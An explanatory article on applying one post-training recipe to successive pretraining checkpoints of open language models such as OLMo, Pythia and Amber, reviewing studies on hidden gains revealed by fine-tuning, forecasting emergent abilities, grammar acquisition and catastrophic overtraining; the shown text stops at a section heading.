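# Applying one post-training recipe to successive checkpoints of a single pretraining run

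## What does it mean to post-train successive checkpoints of one run?

Post-training successive checkpoints is a way to study how the length of a language model's pretraining affects the training that follows it. Researchers take copies of one model saved at different points in its pretraining, put each copy through the same further training, and compare the resulting models. This only works when a developer has published the copies, so most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

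### Pretraining, checkpoints and post-training

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words and fragments of words), and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After every batch of text, an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. A run is one continuous series of these steps, often several hundred thousand.

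Developers save the weights at intervals during a run, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The first purpose is to let a crashed run restart from the last copy. Checkpoints are also useful for research. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs* that researchers who get only the final weights must either work with the finished model or pay to train one from scratch. Every checkpoint is a base model, meaning it hasn't been post-trained. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with another question.

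Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a specialist. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with desired responses, raising the probability of each response given its prompt. Preference tuning uses a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes RL with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes a unit test. Developers often apply these methods in sequence.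 For example, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes using SFT and then DPO to make a chat assistant out of OLMo, the open model of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

### The design and its notation

We write θ(t) for the weights after t tokens of pretraining and P for the post-training recipe, which consists of the data, the objective and settings such as the number of passes over the data and the size of the optimizer's steps. Running P on a copy of checkpoint t produces the model P(θ(t)). Post-training these copies does not affect the pretraining run.

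For example, Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, took the first and last pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, plus others spread evenly between them. They fully fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on four tasks: summarizing, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. Each task used 6,000 training examples and three passes over them. They also trained a separate copy of each checkpoint for five passes on TÜLU, a general mixture of instructions and responses. They then tested every checkpoint alongside its fine-tuned versions. All of this took roughly 1,100 GPU hours on two cards, which is within the means of a university group. Ai2 had already paid for the pretraining, which was the expensive part.

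With SFT, a fixed recipe is almost completely fixed, because every checkpoint trains on the same responses. With RL, only the prompts and the reward stay fixed. The model generates the responses it learns from, so a weak checkpoint and a strong one train on different data. Even with SFT, a fixed number of passes may leave one checkpoint fully trained on the task and another only partly trained, a limitation that Sun and Dredze acknowledge in their own setup.

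### Three curves

Let S be a score on some test. Plotting it against t gives three curves:

- the base score, B(t) = S(θ(t)), before post-training;
- the post-trained score, A(t) = S(P(θ(t))), after it;
- the difference, G(t) = A(t) − B(t), the gain from post-training.

People conflate the second and the third when they say that a later checkpoint "benefits less" from fine-tuning, and the difference matters. The following invented example gives scores out of 100 for four checkpoints of one run under two recipes.

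| Pretraining tokens | Base score | Recipe 1: post-trained | Recipe 1: difference | Recipe 2: post-trained | Recipe 2: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 trillion | 35 | 58 | 23 | 58 | 23 |
| 2 trillion | 48 | 64 | 16 | 62 | 14 |
| 4 trillion | 56 | 67 | 11 | 58 | 2 |

Under recipe 1, the gain from fine-tuning shrinks from 30 points to 11, but the last checkpoint still produces the best finished model. Pretraining has already supplied some of the improvement that fine-tuning gave earlier checkpoints. Under recipe 2, the gain also shrinks at every step, but the last checkpoint produces a worse finished model than the one before it, so stopping pretraining at 2 trillion tokens would have been better. Studies have reported reversals of this kind in real models. Fine-tuning still improves the last checkpoint under recipe 2 by 2 points, so post-trained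 scores can fall between checkpoints even when fine-tuning does no net harm.

The arithmetic behind both cases is one line. Between an earlier checkpoint s and a later one t,

A(t) − A(s) = [B(t) − B(s)] + [G(t) − G(s)].

The post-trained score rises as long as the difference between it and the base score shrinks by less than the base score grows. From 2 to 4 trillion tokens, the base score in the table grows by 8 points. The difference shrinks by 5 points with recipe 1, so the post-trained score rises by 3, but it shrinks by 12 with recipe 2, so the post-trained score falls by 4. On any test with a maximum score, the difference almost inevitably shrinks somewhat, because a base model that scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points.

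The gain from fine-tuning can also grow as pretraining continues. On the tasks that OLMo-1B never picked up in pretraining, Sun and Dredze's average gain rises from 0.06 at step 1,000 to 0.29 at step 342,000 (on a scale from 0 to 1), then stays between 0.26 and 0.30. They write at one point that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, but their averages support this only for the tasks that pretraining had already taught, where the gain gradually falls from 0.05 to about zero.

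The difference is also only as reliable as the base score, and base models are hard to test. Sun and Dredze put four worked examples in each test prompt because untuned models do poorly without them. Even so, the final base checkpoint scored 0.0 on MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, when it had to write out its answer. When they instead took the permitted label with the highest probability under the model, the same checkpoint scored 0.327, about what guessing would give. The fine-tuned version scored 0.786 by the first method and 0.792 by the second. The measured gain from fine-tuning is therefore 0.79 or 0.47 depending on the method, and the first figure largely reflects learning to answer in the right format. This problem affects the post-trained curve much less, which is a reason to look at that curve first.

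Each curve also depends on the test. In-distribution scores measure the task that fine-tuning targets, and out-of-distribution scores measure other tasks. A negative difference in out-of-distribution scores is forgetting, the loss of an ability that the base model had. For instance, fine-tuning OLMo-1B on one set of paraphrase questions lowered its scores on other paraphrase sets.

### Learning-rate schedules

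The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. Developers nearly always raise it from zero over the first few thousand steps (warmup) and shrink it later. Under a cosine schedule the shrinking follows half a cosine wave. Leaving warmup aside, the rate after t tokens of a run planned to last T tokens is

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

which stays close to the peak at first, falls fastest around the middle, and flattens out near the end. With a floor at a tenth of the peak, a common choice, the rate halfway through is still 55% of the peak.

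A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only over a final stretch. The plateau has no fixed length, so a developer can extend it or start a decay from any checkpoint on it. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists models trained with both cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, including Llama 2 70B for the former and OpenCoder 8B, a code model, for the latter.

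A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from the model that a shorter run would have produced, because the developer saved it while the optimizer was still taking large steps. It never went through the final learning rate decay that the finished model did. Groeneveld and colleagues took OLMo-7B at 2.46 trillion tokens and trained it for another 1,000 steps while lowering the learning rate to zero. A linear schedule had already been lowering the rate almost from the start of the run. The extra steps covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what the model had already read, and improved both text prediction and task scores. Researchers disagree about whether the decay also changes how a model responds to post-training.

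### Tokens per parameter

Whether a trillion tokens is a lot depends on the size of the model, so researchers often divide pretraining tokens by parameters. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022, puts the compute-optimal ratio at about 20. This means that for a fixed amount of pretraining computation, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, a model trained at about 20 tokens per parameter reaches the lowest prediction error. The rule doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them far past 20 tokens per parameter.

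*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 7B was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, or about 580 per parameter. By the rule of thumb, the same computation would have given lower prediction error if used to train a model of about 38 billion parameters on 750 billion tokens.

Within a single run, the ratio of tokens to parameters grows in proportion to the tokens seen. OLMo-1B trains on about 4 million tokens per step, so it passes 20 tokens per parameter near step 5,000. Sun and Dredze's earliest trained checkpoint, at step 1,000, has seen about 4 tokens per parameter, and their next, at step 18,000, about 75. Nearly all their measurements therefore come from checkpoints trained well past 20 tokens per parameter.

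### Runs with public checkpoints

The table lists the main open runs. The ratios are rounded and use the developers' figures for size and tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Learning-rate schedule | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion (8 sizes) | 300 billion | 4,260 (smallest) to 25 (largest) | Decay to a tenth of peak | 154 per model |
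| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 190 | Cosine to a tenth of peak | 360 |
| OLMo 1 | 1 billion | 2 trillion in the paper; public checkpoints run to about 3 trillion | 2,000 to 3,000 | Linear to a tenth of peak | Hundreds across the family |
| OLMo 1 | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 350 | Linear to a tenth of peak | Hundreds across the family |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 4.05 trillion | 580 | Cosine, cut short, then linear to zero | Thousands across the family |
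| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 430 | Cosine to a tenth of peak, then linear to zero | Thousands across the family |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.1 trillion | 3,700 | Warmup-stable-decay | 118, plus 10 for long context |

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for this sort of work. According to the model card for *Pythia-70M*, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can vary size while holding the data fixed. Of the 154 checkpoints, 143 are spaced 2.1 billion tokens apart, and the other 11 cover initialization and the first 512 steps. Pythia's weakness is its age, since its larger models stop at token counts that current developers would regard as barely the start of training.

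Amber, from the open-model initiative LLM360, was trained on about four times as many tokens as Pythia. LLM360's *Amber* page offers all 360 checkpoints, evenly spaced about 3.5 billion tokens apart. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* page offers one every 40,000 steps, or 94.4 billion tokens. This spacing is coarse, since the gap between neighbouring checkpoints is nearly a third of Pythia's whole run.

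The two published token counts for OLMo-1B are probably consistent. Groeneveld and colleagues list 2 trillion tokens, while Sun and Dredze list 3 trillion for the same model. Sun and Dredze used a checkpoint from step 738,000, which comes to 3.1 trillion tokens at 4.2 million per step. Groeneveld and colleagues also mention that some of their models continued into a second pass over the data.

Newer releases also include intermediate checkpoints. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* describes checkpoints from each of three stages (pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts) and says that fine-tuning can start from many of them. Apertus, a Swiss family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, has public intermediate checkpoints too.

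### Why stay within one run

Two checkpoints of OLMo-7B that are post-trained with the same recipe differ in how far pretraining has gone. They share the architecture, the tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens) and the source of the data. The effect of more pretraining is harder to isolate by comparing two finished models from different runs. In Groeneveld and colleagues' tests on eight tasks, Pythia 6.9B averages 63.0 and OLMo-7B 69.3. OLMo-7B was trained on about eight times as many tokens, but it also used a different collection of text and has a somewhat different architecture, and any of these could account for the 6-point difference.

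The learning rate and the most recent training data change along with the token count, so successive checkpoints differ in all three. Sun and Dredze left out models trained in several stages, because a change of data mixture partway would have confounded the comparison. They also dropped RedPajama-INCITE, another open model with public checkpoints, after fine-tuning hardly improved it in early trials, so their results describe a model already known to respond to fine-tuning.

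Checkpoints released under one model name can come from more than one run. Ai2 later published closely spaced early checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 of them, 1,000 steps apart, to follow the first 76 billion tokens. According to the card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, these checkpoints come from a restart at the official step 0 and may differ slightly from the original run. The final OLMo 2 7B combines several runs. Walsh and colleagues stopped the cosine schedule at about 4 trillion tokens, with the learning rate still near a fifth of its peak, then ran three midtraining branches of 50 billion tokens each on higher-quality data in different random orders, and averaged the three sets of weights. If a study plots this final model as the last point on the pretraining curve, that point differs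 from the earlier ones in its data, its learning rate and how its weights were produced.

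## What does pretraining add that only fine-tuning reveals?

A base model's score on a task, B(t), can stay at chance throughout pretraining while its score after fine-tuning, A(t), rises from one checkpoint to the next. Someone who tested only the base model would conclude that later pretraining did nothing for the task. The most direct evidence for these hidden gains comes from OLMo-1B. Other researchers have fine-tuned checkpoints to forecast when an ability will appear, or to trace how a model learns grammar. All of this work faces the objection that fine-tuning may be teaching the task.

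### Two groups of tasks in OLMo-1B

Sun and Dredze tested OLMo-1B on 18 datasets. After fine-tuning a checkpoint on one task, they tested it on that task, on related datasets and on the other tasks. After instruction tuning on TÜLU, they used general benchmarks of science knowledge (ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and common sense (HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description).

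On some of these datasets, including HellaSwag, the base model improves early in pretraining and then levels off. Fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, even at early checkpoints where the base model still does badly. On others, including MNLI, BoolQ and the news-summary set XSum, the base model's score doesn't change during pretraining, and changing the number of worked examples in the prompt doesn't help. Fine-tuning raises these scores at every checkpoint, and later checkpoints score higher after fine-tuning than early ones. Pretraining was therefore improving something that MNLI depends on, even though the improvement didn't show in the base model's answers.

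None of the datasets on which the base model improved appear in OLMo's pretraining data, and the model never improved on MNLI and XSum, which are more likely to have leaked into it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaked questions explained the improvement. Sun and Dredze suggest instead that some tasks happen to look like ordinary text. HellaSwag fits this explanation well, since choosing a likely continuation is close to what pretraining trains a model to do.

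The contrast between HellaSwag and MNLI may reflect the different recipes behind the two results. The MNLI models were trained on 6,000 MNLI examples. The HellaSwag scores come from models tuned on TÜLU, a general mixture, so they are weak evidence of what training on 6,000 HellaSwag questions would have done. But the recipe can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Dredze also tested BoolQ under the TÜLU recipe, and it is in the group that improves.

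When a task's base score stays flat, the gain from fine-tuning and the fine-tuned score rise together, because the change in base score, B(t) − B(s), is zero. On these tasks, the average gain rose from 0.06 at step 1,000 to 0.29 at step 342,000, so the fine-tuned models' scores also improved by about 0.22. On tasks like HellaSwag, the gain stays near zero, and the fine-tuned model is about as good as the base model.

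### When the hidden gains run out

Sun and Dredze report that the base model stops improving at about step 342,000, and that performance after fine-tuning stops improving at about step 424,000. At 4.2 million tokens per step, I estimate these points to be 1.4 trillion and 1.8 trillion tokens.

 

Both positions are uncertain. Sun and Dredze's published averages include no checkpoint between step 18,000 and step 342,000, so the curve could have flattened anywhere between about 75 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens. From step 342,000 on, the average gains are 0.286, 0.297, 0.304, 0.297, 0.264 and 0.290. They fine-tuned each checkpoint once per task and estimated uncertainty only by resampling the test questions, which leaves out the variation between training runs. The rise of 0.011 between steps 342,000 and 424,000 is therefore too small to interpret. The safer reading is that most of the hidden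 gain had arrived by 1.4 trillion tokens, and that more than doubling the pretraining after that brought no measurable improvement on these tasks. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that, with other recipes, the same model gets worse when pretrained beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Sun and Dredze conclude that a group with a small budget could stop pretraining early and fine-tune. On a task like MNLI, the base model's score doesn't show when more pretraining has stopped improving the fine-tuned score. But they noticed that fine-tuned scores level off at roughly the same point as base scores on the other tasks, so developers could use those base scores to decide when to stop, without fine-tuning every checkpoint. So far, the evidence for this pattern comes from one model with a billion parameters.

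### Following instructions and losing other skills

After fine-tuning, later checkpoints also depend less on the exact wording of the prompt. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned on prompts that label each part of the input with a heading, then tested three formats: the training format, a plain-language instruction, and the input alone. Early checkpoints of OLMo-1B needed the training format to do well. Later ones did about as well with the plain instruction, which they had not seen in fine-tuning. The final checkpoint of Llama 3 8B, included as a check on a larger model, also did about equally well with those two formats and worst with the input alone. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning teaches a model how to lay out an answer, while further pretraining improves its ability to follow instructions.

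Longer pretraining didn't protect OLMo-1B from losing skills that fine-tuning left out. To measure the loss, Sun and Dredze took the relative change on each dataset,

(score after fine-tuning − base score) / base score,

and averaged it over the datasets outside the training task. Generation scores fell by 61.4% on average in models tuned for classification. In the other direction, tuning for generation changed classification scores by 0.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This asymmetry held at every stage of pretraining. The final Llama 3 8B checkpoint lost 61.0% on generation after classification tuning, and its classification scores changed by 10.6% after generation tuning.

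The two figures aren't directly comparable, however. As Sun and Dredze point out, the base model performed at about chance on the classification tasks, so its scores there had little room to fall. The drop in generation scores may also overstate how much ability the model lost. A model just trained to give one-word labels may stop after one word when asked for a summary, and its score would then collapse even if it could still summarize after a little more training.

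### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If fine-tuning exposes differences between checkpoints that all look equally bad, it might also help predict which future model will succeed without fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built a forecasting method on this idea. They studied emergence, in which models stay at chance on a task up to some scale and then start to improve. Models below that scale all score about the same, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

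The checkpoints came from OpenLLaMA V1, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With prompting alone, the 3B checkpoints stayed at or close to chance, while the 7B and 13B models had begun to improve by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning made the improvement start at weaker checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data made it start at even weaker ones.

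Snell and colleagues measured a checkpoint's strength by its pretraining loss L, the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct next token. Loss falls as a model improves. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, both before and after fine-tuning, so checkpoints from one run could stand in for separately trained models. They described each task with the function

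score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

The score stays at a floor B until the loss drops to E, then rises with slope A. (These are constants, unrelated to the curves A(t) and B(t).) The starting point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

They fitted all the constants to 3B checkpoints fine-tuned on varying amounts of data. Then they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, treating prompting as fine-tuning on almost no data. They took the resulting E as their forecast and compared it with the point where the larger models began to improve.

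| Benchmark | Forecast E (loss) | Actual E (loss) | Furthest successful forecast, in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times ahead |

All four forecasts fall within 0.1 of the actual loss, the margin Snell and colleagues set for success. That margin is fairly generous, since a difference of 0.1 separates LLaMA 2 13B from LLaMA 2 34B. The forecasts are also fragile. For CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raises the error from 0.003 to 0.985. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of fine-tuning data at each size, and using only one of them gives an error of 1.557 or 0.035, depending on which.

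The method was also tried on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even LLaMA 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems. It predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model that large existed to test the prediction.

Later work is a reason for caution about forecasts from a single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs with different random seeds at each of several Pythia sizes. On a task that involves repeating a sequence of numbers, the ability appears at different points in different runs. Some of the smaller models never acquire it, but all ten runs do at 160 and 410 million parameters. A benchmark averages over many questions, so its curve may vary less between runs than the curve for one short pattern. Measuring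 that variation would take several runs of the same model.

### Tracing grammar with small adapters

Fine-tuning can also show the order in which a model acquires related skills. In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara studied this for grammar by fine-tuning checkpoints from 24 stages of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining to do dependency parsing in 33 languages. For each word in a sentence, the model gives its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two, such as subject or object.

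Matsuda and Asahara trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition UV, so that the model computes with W + UV. The rank, which is the number of columns in U and rows in V, is small and limits how much the addition can change. They trained a new adapter at every checkpoint on 300,000 to 600,000 words of annotated text per language, counting repeats. Prompting alone wouldn't have worked because pretraining doesn't teach the definitions of the grammatical labels, the definitions are too long for OLMo 2's prompt limit of 4,096 tokens, and early checkpoints don't keep to the required layout.

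With an adapter, the model reproduced over 90% of the words in the required table after 1,000 to 2,000 pretraining steps, or 4 to 8 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. It learned to parse later. In English, it learned auxiliaries, coordinating conjunctions (such as "and"), determiners and pronouns earlier than nouns, adjectives and adverbs. It also learned subjects and simple modifiers earlier than relations between clauses. The order was broadly similar in French and Czech.

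Results remained unstable for indirect objects in 30 of the 33 languages, and for clauses acting as subjects ("What she said surprised me") in 29. Matsuda and Asahara attribute this to scarce data, inconsistent annotation and real difficulty. Scarcity probably explains much of it. Nine of the test sets contain no indirect objects, and the three languages with stable curves (Bulgarian, Latvian and Russian) are among the four with the most examples. The English test set has only 25 clausal subjects, so one changed answer shifts recall by four percentage points. These late, jagged curves are therefore weak evidence about what the model learns late in pretraining.

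### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

The Czech result shows why it is hard to tell what pretraining added. By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 7B with an adapter scores 92.1% on Czech parsing, nearly the same as its 92.4% on English. Yet most of its pretraining text comes from a collection that keeps only documents a classifier rates as at least 99% likely to be English. The model may have learned Czech from the small amount that passed this filter, since even 0.01% of 3.9 trillion tokens would be 390 million. Alternatively, the adapter may have learned Czech parsing from roughly 410,000 words of annotated Czech, building on the model's existing representations of grammar in general.

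Every checkpoint receives the same fine-tuning data, so a difference in final scores must come from pretraining, apart from noise between runs. Pretraining may have added the ability itself, or it may only have made the model quicker to learn it from examples. Comparing checkpoints can't distinguish these two explanations on its own, because quicker learning alone can produce a higher final score when the number of passes over the data is fixed.

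Sun and Dredze's checkpoint at step 1,000, when pretraining had barely started, serves as a control. On the tasks with flat base scores, fine-tuning improved it only about a fifth as much as it improved later checkpoints. The fine-tuning examples therefore can't produce most of the final score without extensive pretraining, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that fine-tuning alone produces the score. But an early checkpoint may also be a poor learner, so the result doesn't show whether later checkpoints already had the ability or were just better able to learn it from the examples.

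Testing on new datasets helps rule out memorized quirks of the training set. After tuning on MNLI, the final OLMo-1B checkpoint improved from 0.241 to 0.66 on RTE, a different test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some of that improvement must still come from learning how to answer. Researchers also need to subtract what a model gains by learning which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues add a separate constant to their function to account for this kind of improvement.

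Limiting how much fine-tuning can change the weights gives stronger evidence that the model already had an ability. Snell and colleagues repeated their MMLU experiment with rank-1 LoRA, which has 8,192 adjustable numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, instead of about 16.8 million. Improvement started almost as early as with full fine-tuning. Such a small update has much less room to store the facts MMLU tests, so it more likely helps the model use facts it already has. Matsuda and Asahara also cite the small size of their adapters to argue that they are measuring the base model's own ability.

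The same experiments are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning works only as a better prompt. Snell and colleagues tried prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a short series of vectors to place before the prompt. It didn't make improvement start any earlier, and neither did varying the number of worked examples from zero to five. They suggest that the weights may have to change, but note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have more effect. Longer prefixes also made training unstable, so the results may understate what prefix tuning can do.

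The effect of the amount of fine-tuning data is harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only reveals existing abilities. If an ability were already complete, adding data beyond a modest number of examples should make little difference. In the OpenLLaMA experiments, however, improvement began at weaker checkpoints as the amount of data increased. With all of CoLA's training data, improvement had already begun by the weakest checkpoint tested. This suggests that fine-tuning supplies part of the skill, at least for the weaker checkpoints. Snell and colleagues leave the question open, as does the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

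A better test would be to train the same adapters on an invented labelling scheme whose arbitrary rules no pretraining text could contain. If later checkpoints also learned this scheme faster, part of their advantage on real grammar would come from a general ability to learn faster. If they improved only on the real labels, that would be much stronger evidence that pretraining had taught them the grammar itself.

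## Can extra pretraining make the fine-tuned model worse?

Extra pretraining apparently can make the fine-tuned version of OLMo-1B worse. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from several points in its pretraining to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3.09 trillion tokens came out worse than the one pretrained on 2.35 trillion (a lower A(t)), even though the base model had improved over the same stretch (a higher B(t)).

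Catastrophic overtraining means that pretraining beyond some token budget lowers a model's performance after a later modification, such as fine-tuning. The budget at which the decline begins is called the inflection point. Any decline counts under this definition, however small. The name overstates the declines reported in OLMo-1B, which are about 2 to 3%.

### Three runs and three recipes

The experiment used six checkpoints from each of three public runs. The ratios below use sizes of 1, 7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

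| Run | Pretraining tokens at the six checkpoints (trillions) | Tokens per parameter, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | 41 to 3,090 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 11 to 560 |
| Amber | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 | 18 to 190 |

Amber's token counts are approximate. LLM360 released 360 checkpoints, but the list of those used includes one numbered 410.

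Springer and colleagues applied three recipes to every checkpoint. The first uses Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 180,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Developers normally use it for preference tuning, but Springer and colleagues just trained the model to produce the preferred response. The second uses a random 200,000 of the 490,000 examples in TÜLU. The third, LLaVA, turns a language model into one that answers questions about images. It first trains a small adapter that connects the language model to a vision model, then fine-tunes the whole language model as well.

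For the two instruction datasets, the target test was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model, here Llama 3 70B Instruct, compares two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. The usual reference model is GPT-4, but models this small would almost never beat it, so the reference was a model with the same architecture, tuned on the same dataset. Each combination of model and dataset had its own reference, so OLMo-1B's AlpacaEval scores can't be compared with OLMo 2 7B's. AlpacaEval is in-distribution only in the sense that it tests the skill the tuning is supposed to teach; it isn't a held-out part of either dataset.

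The out-of-distribution tests were general benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA (common sense about physical objects) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Each prompt contained five worked examples.

The fine-tuning learning rate could differ between checkpoints, so the recipes were not completely fixed. For instruction tuning, Springer and colleagues tried seven rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁴ and kept the one with the best target score at each checkpoint. This mostly answers the objection that the last checkpoint did worse only because it needed a different rate. However, the rates are far apart, with none between 10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵, so a checkpoint that would have done best at 2×10⁻⁵ was tuned at a less suitable rate.

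Choosing the learning rate by target score also makes the general scores harder to interpret. If a later checkpoint did best on AlpacaEval at a higher rate than an earlier one, fine-tuning would change its weights more, and that alone might make it forget more. A developer who cared about both kinds of score could choose a lower rate and accept slightly worse instruction following.

### What happened to OLMo-1B

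The base model improved on every test as pretraining continued. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the model pretrained on 3.09 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.35 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC. Its HellaSwag and PIQA scores were also lower. Overall, it performed roughly as well as the tuned model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no net benefit under this recipe.

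It isn't clear whether these percentages are percentage points or relative changes. On a win rate near 50%, a relative drop of 3% would be 1.5 percentage points.

A fall in the tuned model's ARC score also means that forgetting increased by more than the fall, because the base model's score was rising. For example, if the tuned score fell by 2 points while the base score rose by 1, fine-tuning must have lowered the later checkpoint's score by 3 points more than it lowered the earlier one's.

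After tuning on TÜLU, scores also declined with pretraining beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, both on AlpacaEval and on general tests. This makes it less likely that the reversal is a quirk of Anthropic-HH, which is an odd choice for supervised fine-tuning because its preferred responses only had to be better than one alternative.

With LLaVA, however, the target score, an average over five tests of image understanding, kept rising with more pretraining. A language model can't process images before this tuning, so there is no base score to compare with. As with MNLI in Sun and Dredze's experiments, the benefit of longer pretraining showed only after fine-tuning. But with more pretraining, the tuned models also lost more of their general abilities. PIQA scores fell outright, and scores on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande fell further behind those of the base model.

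When pretraining improves the base model, that improvement can survive fine-tuning (the tuned score also rises), vanish (the tuned score stays level) or reverse (the tuned score falls). All results below are for OLMo-1B late in pretraining.

| Recipe | Test | Tuned score as pretraining continues | Benefit of the extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | AlpacaEval (target) | Falls by up to 3% | Reverses |
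| Anthropic-HH | ARC | Falls by about 2% | Reverses |
| Anthropic-HH | HellaSwag, PIQA | Falls | Reverses |
| TÜLU | AlpacaEval (target), general tests | Falls | Reverses |
| LLaVA | Image tests (target) | Keeps rising | Survives |
| LLaVA | ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande | Falls further behind the base score | Partly or wholly vanishes |
| LLaVA | PIQA | Falls | Reverses |

So whether a checkpoint is overtrained depends on the recipe and the test as well as on the pretraining. Someone building an image assistant from OLMo-1B would want the last checkpoint if they cared only about images, while someone tuning it on Anthropic-HH would do better with an earlier one.

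### How strong is the evidence for a reversal?

Springer and colleagues averaged the OLMo-1B results over three fine-tuning runs and plotted error bars. Averaging reduces the noise from fine-tuning, such as variation caused by the order of the examples. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the pretraining, because the experiment includes only one pretraining run of OLMo-1B.

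The bigger weakness is that only one checkpoint, at 3.09 trillion tokens, lies beyond the supposed inflection point at about 2.5 trillion. If the checkpoint at 2.35 trillion is the best of the six, the true peak could be anywhere between its neighbours at 1.87 and 3.09 trillion.

The declines on different tests and datasets also all involve that same last checkpoint. If something other than the length of its pretraining makes it hard to fine-tune, every recipe would be affected, and their agreement would be weak evidence about pretraining length. One candidate is its pretraining learning rate, which had been shrinking throughout the run. Another is repeated text, since the last checkpoint had seen some documents twice if OLMo-1B went on to a second pass over its data.

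The choice of tests may also affect how large the reversal appears. The paper's opening figure averages scores on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and HellaSwag, all of which fell after Anthropic-HH tuning. The full set of general tests also includes Winogrande, BoolQ, SciQ and COPA (choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event). An average over the full set could show a different drop.

Earlier work raises some doubt about how general the effect is. Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Isik and colleagues that fitted scaling laws for translation after fine-tuning and found no harm from overtraining. They also cite Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), who continued pretraining past convergence, the point where the loss stops improving, and found that the resulting models transferred better to new tasks. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web-scale data rarely reaches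 convergence, so the two findings don't conflict. That seems fair, but it also means that more pretraining may be harmful in some conditions and helpful in others.

I think the reversal in OLMo-1B is more likely real than not, because it appeared with two quite different instruction datasets and on both target and general tests. The evidence that pretraining length caused it is weaker.

### Does it happen in larger models?

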